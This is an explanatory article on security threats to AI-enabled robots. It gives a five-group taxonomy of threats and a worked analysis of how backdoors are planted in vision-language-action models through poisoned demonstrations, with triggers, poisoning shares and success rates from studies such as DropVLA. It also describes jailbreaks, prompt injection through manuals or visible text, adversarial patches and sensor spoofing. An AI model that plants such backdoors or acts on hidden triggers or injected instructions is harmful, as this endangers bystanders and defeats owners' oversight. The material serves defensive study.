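# Security threats to AI-enabled robots: data, algorithms, platforms, ecosystems and humans

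## What an AI-enabled robot is and what an attacker can want from it

An AI-enabled robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves, using a learned model for at least one of those steps. Robot vacuum cleaners, drones, self-driving cars, laboratory arms and humanoids can all meet this definition, but a welding arm that repeats a fixed programme does not. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish robots in general from physical machines that continuously couple learned perception and decisions with action.

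Security threats to AI-enabled robots are deliberate ways of making them misbehave, stop, leak information or do harm. They fall into five groups (data, algorithms, platforms, ecosystems and humans). Each threat acts on a particular part of the robot or a person near it, so this section describes the parts first.

### One arm, one cup

A person might tell a robot arm on a kitchen bench to "put the blue cup on the plate". Speech software would first turn the words into text. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same instruction, in written form, on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed robot common in laboratories.

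The arm needs images of the cup and measurements of its joint positions. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a typical small set-up for an arm called the SO-101. One camera looks down from above, a second is mounted on the wrist, and sensors output six numbers for the joints and the gripper.

The robot then decides how to move. In older robots, separate programs do this in steps: one locates the cup, another plans a path as a series of waypoints, and a third turns the waypoints into motor commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes this order as sense, plan, act. Many newer robots do most of this with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides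 the model into three parts: a visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers, a language model combines those with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement. On the Franka arm, each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper closes.

A function that turns observations into actions is a policy. For a VLA model it has the form

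$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell),$$

which gives the probability of action *a* at time *t*, given everything the robot has observed so far (*o*) and the instruction (*ℓ*). The symbol *θ* stands for the model's parameters, or weights, often several billion numbers. Training sets them. People record demonstrations of the task, and the training program adjusts *θ* until the demonstrators' actions become likely under the policy. An attacker can therefore tamper with *o* or *ℓ* while the robot works, or get at *θ* beforehand through the demonstrations.

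The model's output reaches the motors through a motion controller, which compares each joint's target position with the position the sensors report and adjusts the motor to shrink the difference. The controller does this even if the target makes no sense.

After the arm moves, the cameras show a slightly different scene and the process starts again. This cycle, in which each action changes what the robot senses next, is called a closed loop. It lets the arm correct small mistakes, but they can also grow, because if the hand drifts left, the next picture is taken from further left. Li, Yin and colleagues add that a deceptive object left in the scene affects the policy again with each new image.

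The loop has gaps. To move smoothly, many VLA models predict a chunk of several actions from a single look. On the SO-101 a chunk holds ten sets of joint targets, issued every 33.3 milliseconds, so one prediction covers a third of a second. Early measurements put the whole cycle at 3.38 rounds per second, which means that the arm ran through most of each chunk on an old picture. (A new prediction replaces whatever remains of the previous chunk.)

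A careful builder also puts a safety layer between the policy and the motors. This is a mechanism outside the learned model that limits speed, force or position, or stops the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that changes the policy's command as little as possible to keep the robot inside a set of states the engineers have marked as safe. This is stronger than training the model to be careful, because it holds in situations that never came up in training. But it enforces only the limits the engineers wrote down. Limits on speed and force, for example, would not stop an arm from gently lowering the cup into the rubbish bin. The section on attacks that cross the groups covers how well safety layers hold up against someone trying to defeat them.

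### The computers behind the arm

The camera driver, the policy and the motion controller are separate programs that must exchange messages. Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, for this. Despite its name, it is a messaging layer that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A program publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. Images are sent on one topic and joint targets on another. Feng and colleagues treat these topics as the boundary between the software that makes decisions and the software that serves the hardware. A program that can publish false joint targets can move the arm without access to the model.

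The model may run on a remote machine instead of the robot's onboard computer. The SO-101's policy ran this way, and every request sent over the network included the instruction, so changing one text field changed the next chunk of movement without retraining. Whoever controls such a link can read what the robot sees and alter what it does. The same connection, or a similar one, usually carries a fleet owner's logs and over-the-air updates, which deliver new software or a new model to the robot through a network.

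Some decision-making is moving even further from the robot. The system in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), built for a competition in simulated housework, uses a VLA model for most tasks. It passes 14 others to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, because Astra could do some tasks that the VLA model could not. A real household robot that worked this way would also depend on an outside company's model.

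### Who touches the robot, and when

A robot's lifecycle runs from the first recorded demonstration to disposal, and different people handle the robot at each stage.

Data collection involves many organisations. Operators steer robots by remote control to record demonstrations, and laboratories pool the recordings. Open X-Embodiment, a collection behind many VLA models, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot from 21 institutions, so a team that downloads it relies on all 21 to have handled their data carefully. One organisation typically builds the general model, and another fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of its own recordings. The second organisation may rent a training service, which adds a third party.

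During integration, an integrator bolts the arm to the bench, mounts the cameras, connects programs from several suppliers and sets the limits of the safety layer. Once the robot is deployed, the people around it can change what its cameras see without a password. They include the site operator, the person giving instructions, the cleaner and a visitor who leaves a mug with an odd pattern on the table.

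Updating returns a robot to the earlier stages. A supplier sends out a new model or software fix, often to many robots at once, and Yang and colleagues point out that one defective update can give all of them the same fault. They also list problems at retirement: unsupported machines stay in use, old models remain reachable through forgotten connections, and nobody deals with the credentials.

Responsibility for a robot is divided among a hardware maker, a model developer, an integrator and a site operator, whereas a single provider typically controls a chatbot's model, servers and interface. Yang and colleagues want contracts to set out each party's share before anyone builds the robot. The division helps attackers because tampering at one company can stay dormant until the robot is at work in another company's building, and neither company may have the records to connect the tampering to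 its effects.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can access, because "the robot was hacked" is too vague to test or defend against.

On the kitchen bench, the attacker might want any wrong action, such as a dropped cup. They might instead want a specific action, such as putting the cup in the bin every time, or no action, with the arm frozen while the person repeats the request. They may also want the camera's view of the kitchen, or want to turn the robot against others, by making it strike a bystander or by using its computer to break into the rest of the network. Some of these goals are much harder to achieve than others. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that earlier attacks on VLA models mostly produced failure or paralysis, and that steering a robot through a long sequence of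 the attacker's choosing was largely unexplored. A milder aim is to waste the robot's time. In *SABER* (2026), an attack designed only to do this lengthened action sequences by 55% on average in tests across several VLA models.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the property they violate. Making a robot act wrongly or as the attacker chooses violates integrity, freezing its arm violates availability, and spying violates privacy. For generative models NIST adds misuse, the closest category to turning a robot against others. The taxonomy covers models and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity, but a robot's owner has to worry about both.

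An attacker's knowledge of a model is usually described as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and, as *When Alignment Fails* (2025) explains, can calculate exactly how a small change in the image shifts the resulting action. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters and, in that paper's definition, sees only the model's output. Real cases also fall between these categories or outside them. The attacker in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) can watch only the opening part of a run, while the attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) knows little more than the model's name and cannot query it. Labels can also be misleading, as with a deceptive printed pattern discussed in *Physical AI* (2026). The pattern is described as "model-agnostic",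 but designing it requires access to the visual encoder's internal values, which an attacker who can only look at the robot doesn't have.

An attacker also needs access, which is separate from knowledge. For the cup, this might mean slipping recordings into the training data, editing the weights before the integrator installs them, placing an object in the scene, getting onto the network, or persuading a person. Some attacks need more than one of these. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular object, is present. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the model's later inputs, so the behaviour has to be planted and the object brought into the kitchen. An attack that sounds severe in a paper's abstract may assume access that few real attackers have, so it is worth checking the assumptions before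 the results.

### Reading an attack success rate

Papers most often report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached the stated goal. This rate is easy to misread. The four arms below are invented examples, with 100 trials in each condition.

| Arm | Cup task completed, no attack | Cup task completed, under attack | Attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
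| A | 95 | 40 | any failure | 60% |
| B | 45 | 40 | any failure | 60% |
| C | 95 | 5 | cup in the bin | 50% |
| D | 20 | 5 | cup in the bin | 90% |

Arms A and B have the same attack success rate, but the attack caused about 55 more failures per hundred trials on A and only about five more on B, which already performed badly without it. Arms C and D both carry a backdoor. D's looks far more effective, but C is the more dangerous arm because D succeeds at the cup task only one time in five and would never pass the owner's first test.

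This matters in practice because, for attacks that aim at any failure, Li, Zhao and colleagues compute the attack success rate as one minus the robot's success rate under attack. They warn that this counts the model's ordinary failures as successes for the attacker. Such failures can be very common. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used VLA model, in the LIBERO simulator, a standard set of tabletop tasks. The model completed 94% of the original tasks, but only 39% when familiar elements were recombined, for example by naming a different target object. For the recombined tasks, the formula would give an attack success rate of 61% even though nobody attacked the robot.

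The result on a real Franka arm is harder to interpret. With a printed pattern placed in the scene, the arm failed 42.5% of its trials and finished the other 57.5%. A separate copy of the same base model, with an untriggered backdoor, finished 60%. The comparison is loose because the two models differ, but it leaves open how many of the failures the pattern caused.

The number of trials also affects how precisely a success rate can be measured. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran their real-arm evaluations over 200 trials. Even if trials are independent, 200 of them leave a rate near 50% uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 354 trials of each policy. Robot trials are seldom independent, since runs from one afternoon share the same lighting and calibration, so more trials are needed.

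### Security and safety

Engineers have traditionally distinguished safety, which concerns accidents such as random faults and unintended interactions, from security, which concerns deliberate acts. Feng and colleagues mention that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. The distinction works tolerably well for an office computer, but once software moves a robot's body, an accident and a deliberate act can cause the same physical event.

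An accident and an attack can put a person in front of a car in the same danger. In San Francisco, a deployed self-driving taxi accidentally dragged a pedestrian after its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying put. Neupane and colleagues recount that in 2015 a remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee, also a product on sale, could send instructions to the steering and brakes while the car was on the road, and that the maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

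Accidents and attacks can also work through the same mechanism. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. Obstacles seem further from the robot's path than they are, so the planner leaves too little room, and the collision monitor approves the route because it relies on the same faulty estimate. An attacker alone with the robot for a minute could cause the same failure by turning the mount by hand.

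A congested network can delay a robot's reactions, and so can an attacker who does nothing except slow its messages down. The distance a robot must keep from a person depends on how fast it can react. In an illustrative calculation by the same authors, a robot moving at 1 metre per second must keep 1.9 metres from a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, and each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. There is also little chance to review a robot's output first, as there is with a chatbot's text, because a motor may have applied the force before any check finishes.

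Safety evidence can only partly support a security claim, because it concerns how often things go wrong by chance. By a standard rule of thumb, 300 independent runs without an incident support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1% under the conditions of those runs. But an attacker who knows which rare conditions cause a failure can create them on the first day rather than waiting for them to arise.

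## The five groups of threat and how an attack is placed in them

An attack on the kitchen arm usually affects more than one part of it. For example, suppose someone adds a bad recording to the training data. Training on it alters the policy's weights, the policy outputs a bad joint target, and the motor controller carries it out, so the arm drops a cup. The recording, the model and the motors all contribute to the failure, so placing the attack in one group requires a rule for choosing which part counts.

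An attack belongs to the group that covers whatever the attacker corrupts or exploits first. The bad recording makes this a data attack, although the damage came through the motors. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for robots that run on large general-purpose models, placing a risk where it mainly enters the system rather than where the harm appears.

### The five definitions

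Data attacks corrupt information that the robot learns from or acts on. This information includes recorded demonstrations and their labels, sensor readings, maps, and the notes some robots keep about earlier tasks. This group includes sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false physical signal so that it reports something untrue.

In an algorithm attack, the attacker leaves the trained model intact and exploits how it responds to an input that the sensors report correctly. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. Prompt injection places instructions in material that a language model should treat only as information.

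Platform attacks target the robot's computers, operating system, internal network and firmware, which is the software built into parts such as motor controllers. A developer's own training server also counts as part of the platform. These attacks commonly use malware, which is software that runs on a machine to serve an attacker against the owner's wishes.

Ecosystem attacks come through something the owner or developer gets from others and trusts, such as a ready-made model, a software package, an over-the-air update, a cloud service or another robot in the fleet. Datasets stay in the data group even when they come from others, because whoever trains on a dataset can at least look through the recordings, while inspecting a finished model's billions of weights reveals very little.

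Human attacks exploit a person's trust or a position of trust. The attacker may deceive an operator, bribe an installer, or hold a job that gives access to the robot. Every attack has a person behind it, so without a limit this group would include the other four. As a check, an attack belongs in another group if a stranger could have done the same thing without anyone's help.

Private preparation doesn't count as the first step of an attack. Someone might build a backdoored model by poisoning their own copy of a dataset, but nobody else relied on that copy. The attack begins when they pass the model off as trustworthy, which makes it an ecosystem attack. Editing a robot's weights is not a separate group, because the attacker must first reach the weights through a computer, a supplier or a person.

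### When the attacker plants it and when it takes effect

The groups don't show when an attack happens, so each attack is also classified by the stage of the robot's lifecycle at which the attacker plants it and the stage at which it takes effect. The two stages are the same for a laser pointed at a moving robot, but a backdoor can take effect months after it is planted.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a backdoor into five phases. An attacker implants it in demonstrations, captions or maps. It lies dormant through training and ordinary tests until an innocent-looking object or sign activates it. The robot then makes a bad prediction or movement, and may store the result as legitimate experience. The two lifecycle entries mark the implanting and the activation. If someone later trains a model on the stored result, this implants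 the attack again and requires a new pair of entries.

An outside attacker can also exploit retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy mentioned earlier, describes programs that detect attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these programs on signals from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the program to ignore a real attack later. A robot that learns from its own logs is vulnerable to the same attack.

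The table sorts attacks by threat group and by the stage at which the attacker plants them. Each attack takes effect during deployment unless its cell gives another stage in brackets. The examples illustrate where an attack would fit in the table, and including one does not mean that anyone has carried it out.

| Planted during | Data | Algorithms | Platform | Ecosystem | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
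| Data collection | An attacker buys a lapsed web address on a dataset's download list and puts bad files there | – | Malware on a recording robot alters its joint readings | A supplier's recording program contains malware | A hired demonstrator records bad demonstrations |
| Training | An outsider's false labels enter the training set | – | An intruder edits weights on the developer's server | A rented training service adds a backdoor | A bribed engineer passes a model that failed its tests |
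| Integration | A false wall enters the building map | A manual loaded for the language model contains a hidden instruction | A motor controller arrives from the workshop with altered firmware | The integrator downloads a tampered model | A fake email persuades an installer to raise the speed limit |
| Deployment | A laser makes a sensor report a false obstacle | A printed pattern makes the arm miss the cup | An intruder publishes false joint targets | A hijacked cloud service returns false plans | A caller posing as the supplier gets an operator to override a stop |
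| Updating | Staged events enter the logs used for retraining | A new edition of the manual contains a hidden instruction | An intruder restores old firmware with a known flaw | The supplier's update server sends out a malicious update | A technician approves a false update after a phone call |
| Retirement | – | – | Passwords from a scrapped robot open others still at work | A forgotten cloud account exposes old recordings (retirement) | A worker sells a robot that still holds video of a home (retirement) |

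The example of the lapsed web address comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, still updates. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address controls what the next person downloads from it. The training-service example comes from Vassilev and colleagues: an outside trainer can add a backdoor through the training code.

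The empty cells mark stages where there is no trained model to exploit yet, or no working robot left to mislead. Attackers can plant something at every other stage, but nearly all the effects appear during deployment. A site operator who inspects only the working robot therefore sees most attacks at their last step.

### Hard cases

Suppose a sticker on the table makes the arm drop the cup. If no one has tampered with the model, the sticker is an adversarial patch, a printable pattern that acts as an adversarial example when a camera captures it. This is an algorithm attack carried out during deployment. But the same sticker could instead trigger a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier through poisoned recordings, which would make it a data attack.

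Photographs of the table can't show whether the sticker was a patch or a backdoor trigger. An investigator could run the robot on a copy of the model trained on clean data and show it the sticker. If the robot still drops the cup, the sticker is probably a patch. If it doesn't, a backdoor becomes more likely but isn't certain, because a patch tuned to one model can fail on another. An owner who downloaded the only version of a model has no clean copy to compare it with.

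A poisoned model on a public download site can be an ecosystem attack or a data attack, depending on how it was poisoned. It is an ecosystem attack if the attacker made the model or replaced a legitimate one, and a data attack if an honest laboratory unknowingly trained the model on poisoned recordings. Checking a digital signature can expose a file that someone swapped after publication, but the laboratory's poisoned model would carry a valid signature, so only checks on the data or the model's behaviour could catch it. Both cases also carry a platform risk because, as MITRE notes, loading a model often runs code saved in the file.

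Gong and colleagues assign BadVLA, an attack that plants a backdoor in a VLA model, to their model layer because it corrupts the model file. They put a tampered package of SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, in their ecosystem layer. Under the five groups, both would be ecosystem attacks if the owner obtained the model or package from outside. This grouping keeps together two threats that the same purchasing and download checks address, but it separates the backdoored model from other attacks on models.

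A LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can aim a laser at one to make it report an obstacle that isn't there. This is a data attack, because the sensor's hardware is intact but its reading is false. A laser strong enough to burn out the sensor would be a platform attack. Projecting a misleading pattern onto a wall would be an algorithm attack, because the camera would report the pattern correctly and the model would misinterpret it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes an attacker who fits a device between a robot's camera and its computer to alter the images on the way. That would be a platform attack because it tampers with the hardware, although the model might receive the same false picture from a spoofed sensor.

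The hardest attack to place is a paid demonstrator recording bad demonstrations, which could fit the data group or the human group. The recordings are corrupt data, but they enter the training set only because an employer trusted the person making them, so the rule places the attack in the human group. If an anonymous contributor uploaded the same movements to an open dataset, the attack would belong in the data group. MITRE, by contrast, lists false labels from a hired labelling service as a compromise of the data supply. There is a good argument for that choice, because screening the recordings could catch the problem whoever made them. Placing the attack in the human group adds a reason to look at hiring, supervision and who reviews the work.

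A hostile spoken order can fall into four groups:

- An authorised operator tells the arm to hit someone, and it obeys. The operator has abused a position of trust, so this is a human attack.
- A visitor talks the language model out of its rules. This is a jailbreak and an algorithm attack.
- A visitor gives an ordinary order and the robot obeys because it has no check on who is speaking. The attacker has exploited missing access control, which is a platform weakness.
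- An attacker plays a sound that people cannot hear but the microphone registers as speech. This is sensor spoofing and a data attack.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, put inaudible commands under human-robot interaction instead, because the commands arrive through the channel people use to talk to the robot. Nagaraja and colleagues treat a "malicious or unwitting user" as one class of attacker, but the two need different defences, because training can teach an unwitting user to recognise a trick but doesn't help against a malicious user.

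### What other schemes make easier or harder to see

The simplest alternative is to separate physical attacks from digital ones. Neupane and colleagues mention an example of each. In 2020 researchers subtly altered a roadside speed limit sign and made commercially available Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. The remote takeover of the Jeep was entirely digital. This division shows whether the attacker had to be nearby. But it groups the laser, the adversarial patch and the backdoor's trigger together as physical, and it has no obvious place for a backdoor that needs both a poisoned file and a sticker.

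Other schemes follow the parts of the robot. Neupane and colleagues divide its attack surfaces into perception, planning and control, and treat ethics and law, and human-robot interaction, separately. Surve and colleagues use seven layers for humanoids: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware such as ROS 2, decision-making, applications and the social interface. An engineer can use such a scheme to find which boundary inside the robot needs a check, but it is less helpful for finding out when an attack began. Surve and colleagues discuss data poisoning and adversarial attacks together as threats to decision-making, although poisoning may happen a year before the robot is delivered, while an adversarial attack happens in front of the robot.

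They also argue that their layers are natural boundaries in humanoids, because 39 attacks from 89 studies clustered around them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same review found that researchers on machine learning, middleware, hardware and sensors mostly work separately, and their papers would cluster in much the same way. The review also found few papers on human-robot interaction, and a count of published attacks partly reflects what researchers chose to study.

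Feng and colleagues use four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud–edge and data. The last covers training infrastructure, shared datasets and over-the-air updates, which they note are missing from a scheme based on perception, planning and control. The layers meet at named interfaces, which makes it easier to trace a fault from one layer to the next. But no layer covers people, so a deceived technician would appear only through whatever the technician then changed. They describe their division as a balance between tracing faults and working for many kinds of robot, and don't claim it is the only good one.

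The scheme by Gong and colleagues is the closest to the five groups. Its layers are the foundation model, the robot that carries it, the supporting ecosystem and the governance impact. They sorted 96 papers this way and recorded each attack's target, lifecycle stage, mechanism, required access and effect separately, which preserves detail that a single label would lose. The governance layer, which covers accountability, regulation and wider social harm, fits awkwardly because it is defined by where the main consequences fall, which conflicts with the rule of classifying a risk by where it enters.

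Lifecycle schemes classify threats mainly by when they occur. Liu and colleagues study robots with world models, which are learned models that predict how a robot's actions will change its surroundings. Their stages run from data collection through training to perception, prediction, choice of action, execution, and long-term use of memory and tools. This ordering shows how far one corruption can spread. If a poisoned world model generates practice data for other robots, it can contaminate policies whose developers never handled the original poisoned files. But the scheme mixes timescales, since data collection takes months while perception and choice of action can both happen within one turn of the closed loop. It also doesn't identify which organisation was in charge at each stage.

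NIST's taxonomy is the most precise about what the attacker needs. Besides goals and knowledge, it separates six capabilities, including control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs after deployment. It also distinguishes poisoners who can change the labels from those who cannot. Its main gap for robots is that it has no platform group. Another drawback is that sorting by goal splits a single technique across several groups. Prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because an attacker can use it for any of them.

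MITRE's catalogue follows the course of an attacker's campaign. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, each defined by a purpose such as reconnaissance, gaining access, keeping it or causing damage. MITRE draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by security teams, and it labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Without these labels, a speculative attack would look as well established as a common one. MITRE labels tampering with AI hardware before delivery as only feasible, for example, but tampering with models as realized. The purposes can be too broad for a robot owner, though. Adversarial stickers and laser pointers share an entry for physical equipment that an attacker might acquire, even though stickers exploit the model and laser pointers can falsify the sensor's reading.

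### The objection that the groups overlap

One objection to the five groups is that they may not be real divisions, because in the hard cases small changes to the scenario move an attack from one group to another. Nagaraja and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They modelled a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model in the cloud, and sorted threats into conventional cyberattacks, adversarial attacks on perception and attacks through language. They then examined six points where information crosses into or out of a protected part of the system, and concluded that the categories "do not partition cleanly". For instance, all three kinds of attack were possible at the link between the robot and its nearby server, where an attacker could intercept messages, disturb the sensor data, or place written instructions where the robot's camera would pick them up.

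This was an analysis of a design, with no attacks on a working robot, but the point is sound. It shows that different attacks can target the same link, which is separate from whether one attack can have several labels. The three attacks on that link still need different defences. Encrypting and authenticating the messages would help against interception, but not against a written instruction shown to the camera, because the image of it would still be delivered intact.

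The better reply to the objection is that the groups show who is responsible for defence. Feng and colleagues give a similar reason for their layers, which separate responsibilities and trust domains. With the five groups, whoever collects and checks the data is responsible for defending against data attacks, the model's developer for algorithm attacks, whoever maintains the computers for platform attacks, suppliers and those who approve them for ecosystem attacks, and whoever trains staff and grants authority for human attacks. Overlap matters less for this purpose, since two organisations can both be responsible for defending against the same attack. The lifecycle entries also help, because the party who could have stopped an attack from being planted is often not the one who can limit the damage. For example, a supplier may have let a backdoor in, while the integrator's safety layer protects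 bystanders from it.

Placing an attack in a group, however, requires knowing how it began. After an incident, the operator may know only that the robot's arm swung the wrong way. Until an investigation explains why, the groups are more useful as a checklist of possible causes than as a diagnosis.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures come from a mismatch between a robot's reasoning and its physical situation, and cannot be traced to a flaw in the language model or the machinery alone. An otherwise sensible plan can ignore friction or force, and steps that are each safe can add up to a dangerous movement. An attacker could request such steps without corrupting anything. This attack is harder to place. Under the rule, it counts as an algorithm attack, which points to the model's developer, but the integrator who joined the model to that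 particular arm and set its limits may be the one able to fix it.

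## Data: poisoned training sets and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker in this section can add or alter some of the recorded demonstrations but cannot change the training code or the weights. For example, the attacker might upload recordings to a shared dataset or edit a public copy of one. Later sections cover suppliers who train a backdoor into a model and employees who record bad demonstrations.

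Untargeted poisoning makes the policy worse overall, so the kitchen arm drops more cups and its owner probably notices. Targeted poisoning makes the policy take a specific wrong action in a specific ordinary situation. Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of driving data that look realistic but train a model to assign a low penalty to a hazardous lane change. A test would reveal this only if it included that kind of lane change.

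A backdoor ties the wrong action to a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain, though the trigger can look normal. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used physical objects placed in the scene as triggers. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task, so the attack needs no change to the robot's surroundings.

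### The attacker's problem in symbols

The developer trains the model, and the attacker influences only what the developer trains it on. This puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{B}} \; J\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(o,a)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} L\big(\pi_\theta(o),\, a\big)$$

The right-hand part describes ordinary training. *D_c* is the set of clean demonstrations and *D_p* is the set of poisoned ones. Each example pairs an observation *o*, which here includes the instruction, with a recorded action *a*. The loss *L* measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded action, and training adjusts the parameters *θ* to minimize the total loss. The resulting parameters, *θ\**, depend on the poison.

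On the left, *J* is the attacker's score for the finished model. For untargeted poisoning it could be the failure rate, and for targeted poisoning the chance of the chosen wrong action in the chosen situation. For a backdoor it has to reward both the attacker's action when the trigger is present and normal success when it is absent. The budget, *𝓑*, contains all the poisoned sets the attacker could use undetected. It might allow changes to at most 4% of the demonstrations and require the changed ones to look plausible on playback.

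Solving the left-hand part properly takes a lot of computation, since scoring a single candidate *D_p* means training a whole model on it. In the two main experiments below, the researchers avoided this by picking a trigger and a wrong action by hand, writing them into some demonstrations and relying on normal training to teach the model to link the two.

### Ten samples in a linear policy

A much smaller policy shows why that can be enough. Suppose it decides how far the hand moves along one axis, in centimetres:

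$$a = w\,x + v\,t$$

Here *x* is the measured distance to the cup and *w* is the weight the policy gives it. *t* is 1 if the trigger is visible and 0 if it isn't, and *v* is how far the trigger shifts the hand. Clean data always has *t* = 0. The attacker adds *k* samples in which the trigger is visible and the recorded movement is too long by *δ*.

Hold *w* fixed at its correct value. The only parts of the loss that still depend on *v* are

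$$k\,(v-\delta)^2 + \lambda v^2.$$

The first term is the squared error on the poisoned samples. The second is a penalty of strength *λ* on large weights, a common addition in training. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*(*v* − *δ*) + *λv* = 0, and therefore

$$v = \frac{\delta k}{k+\lambda}.$$

With 10 poisoned samples, *λ* = 1 and a shift of 10 cm, *v* is 100/11, or about 9.1 cm. One sample would already give 5 cm, and 100 would give 9.9 cm.

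The number of clean samples doesn't appear in this formula. Because *t* is 0 in all of them, the term *vt* is also 0, so only the ten poisoned samples and the penalty determine *v*. If the attacker instead tried to shift every movement by a constant *b*, without a trigger, each clean sample would pull *b* towards zero. With 990 clean samples and the same 10 poisoned ones, *b* would be 100/1001 of a centimetre, or about 1 mm. The trigger therefore makes the same ten samples roughly ninety times as effective.

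Tests without the trigger find nothing for the same reason. They all have *t* = 0, so the output is *wx*, exactly what a clean policy would produce, whatever the value of *v*. A million such tests are no better than one. (If *w* were free to move during training, it would absorb a little of the 0.9 cm that *v* leaves over, so clean behaviour might shift slightly.)

The example overstates the attacker's power, partly because training programs usually average the error over all *n* samples instead of adding it up. The formula then becomes *v* = *δk*/(*k* + *λn*), so the share of poisoned data does matter. With a penalty of 0.001, ten poisoned samples in a thousand still produce 9.1 cm, but ten in a million produce only a millimetre.

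The other problem is that a real network has no separate *v*, because the same weights handle the trigger and everything else. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) analysed a version of the OpenVLA model and found that clean demonstrations dominate the updates to these shared weights. Clean and poisoned samples can even push the weights in opposite directions, which further weakens what the model learns from the few poisoned samples. In the LIBERO simulator, the paper's attack takes over a whole movement sequence with 1% of the data poisoned. However, it uses a special two-stage optimisation, and an attacker who only contributes data doesn't choose how the developer trains the model.

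### Making the gripper let go

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the attack that used the least poisoned data. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open VLA model with seven billion parameters, on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten simulated tasks with 432 recorded demonstrations. To poison a demonstration, they drew a red circle in the top left corner of the camera image while the gripper was holding something, and changed the recorded gripper command from "closed" to "open" for a short stretch.

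The stretch had to be at least as long as the model's action chunk. Training cuts each demonstration into overlapping windows, here eight steps long. If only one step had the new command, different windows would train the model on contradictory actions for nearly the same moment. Xu, Li and colleagues therefore changed eight steps in a row.

They then tested the model in the simulator, showing the circle when the arm lifted an object. An attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. With 0.31% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 98.7% of trials, averaged over three training runs. When no circle appeared, the backdoored model's task success rate was 99.2% of the clean model's. In a separate test with the trigger removed, the attack never succeeded.

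A share of 0.31% of 432 demonstrations is about one demonstration, but that one supplies many poisoned samples. The recordings average 123 frames, and roughly half the frames in a poisoned recording carry the trigger, so *k* in the linear example is closer to sixty than to one. The task was also easy for an attacker because it required flipping only one number at one recognisable moment, and the robot did not have to learn any new movement.

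A word in the instruction was a far less dependable trigger. Adding "carefully" worked every time when 5% of the demonstrations were poisoned, but the success rate averaged 66.7% at 1.25%, with a standard deviation of 57 points, and 31.2% at 0.31%. A spread that wide over three runs means that training implanted the trigger almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. An attacker who poisoned so few demonstrations could not predict whether the trigger would work, or check it before the developer released the model.

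A triangle, a larger circle and a circle at 20% opacity all worked about as well as the original circle. Position mattered much more. With the model trained on the visual trigger alone, success fell to 85.5% when the circle was moved to the bottom right corner and to 0.5% when it was moved to the centre, so the model had evidently learned to respond to a red mark in one part of the image. The backdoor carried over to LIBERO-Goal, a suite absent from the fine-tuning data, where the gripper opened in 96.3% of the 134 trials in which the robot got hold of an object.

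Someone near a robot can't draw a circle on its camera image, so Xu, Li and colleagues also tested a physical trigger, a blue cube on the table. They used a real Franka arm, a different VLA model (π0-fast) and 4% poisoned data. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They attribute the lower success rate to the camera's changing view, which shifts the cube's position in the image as the arm moves. That fits the result for the relocated circle, but the model, trigger and tasks also changed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

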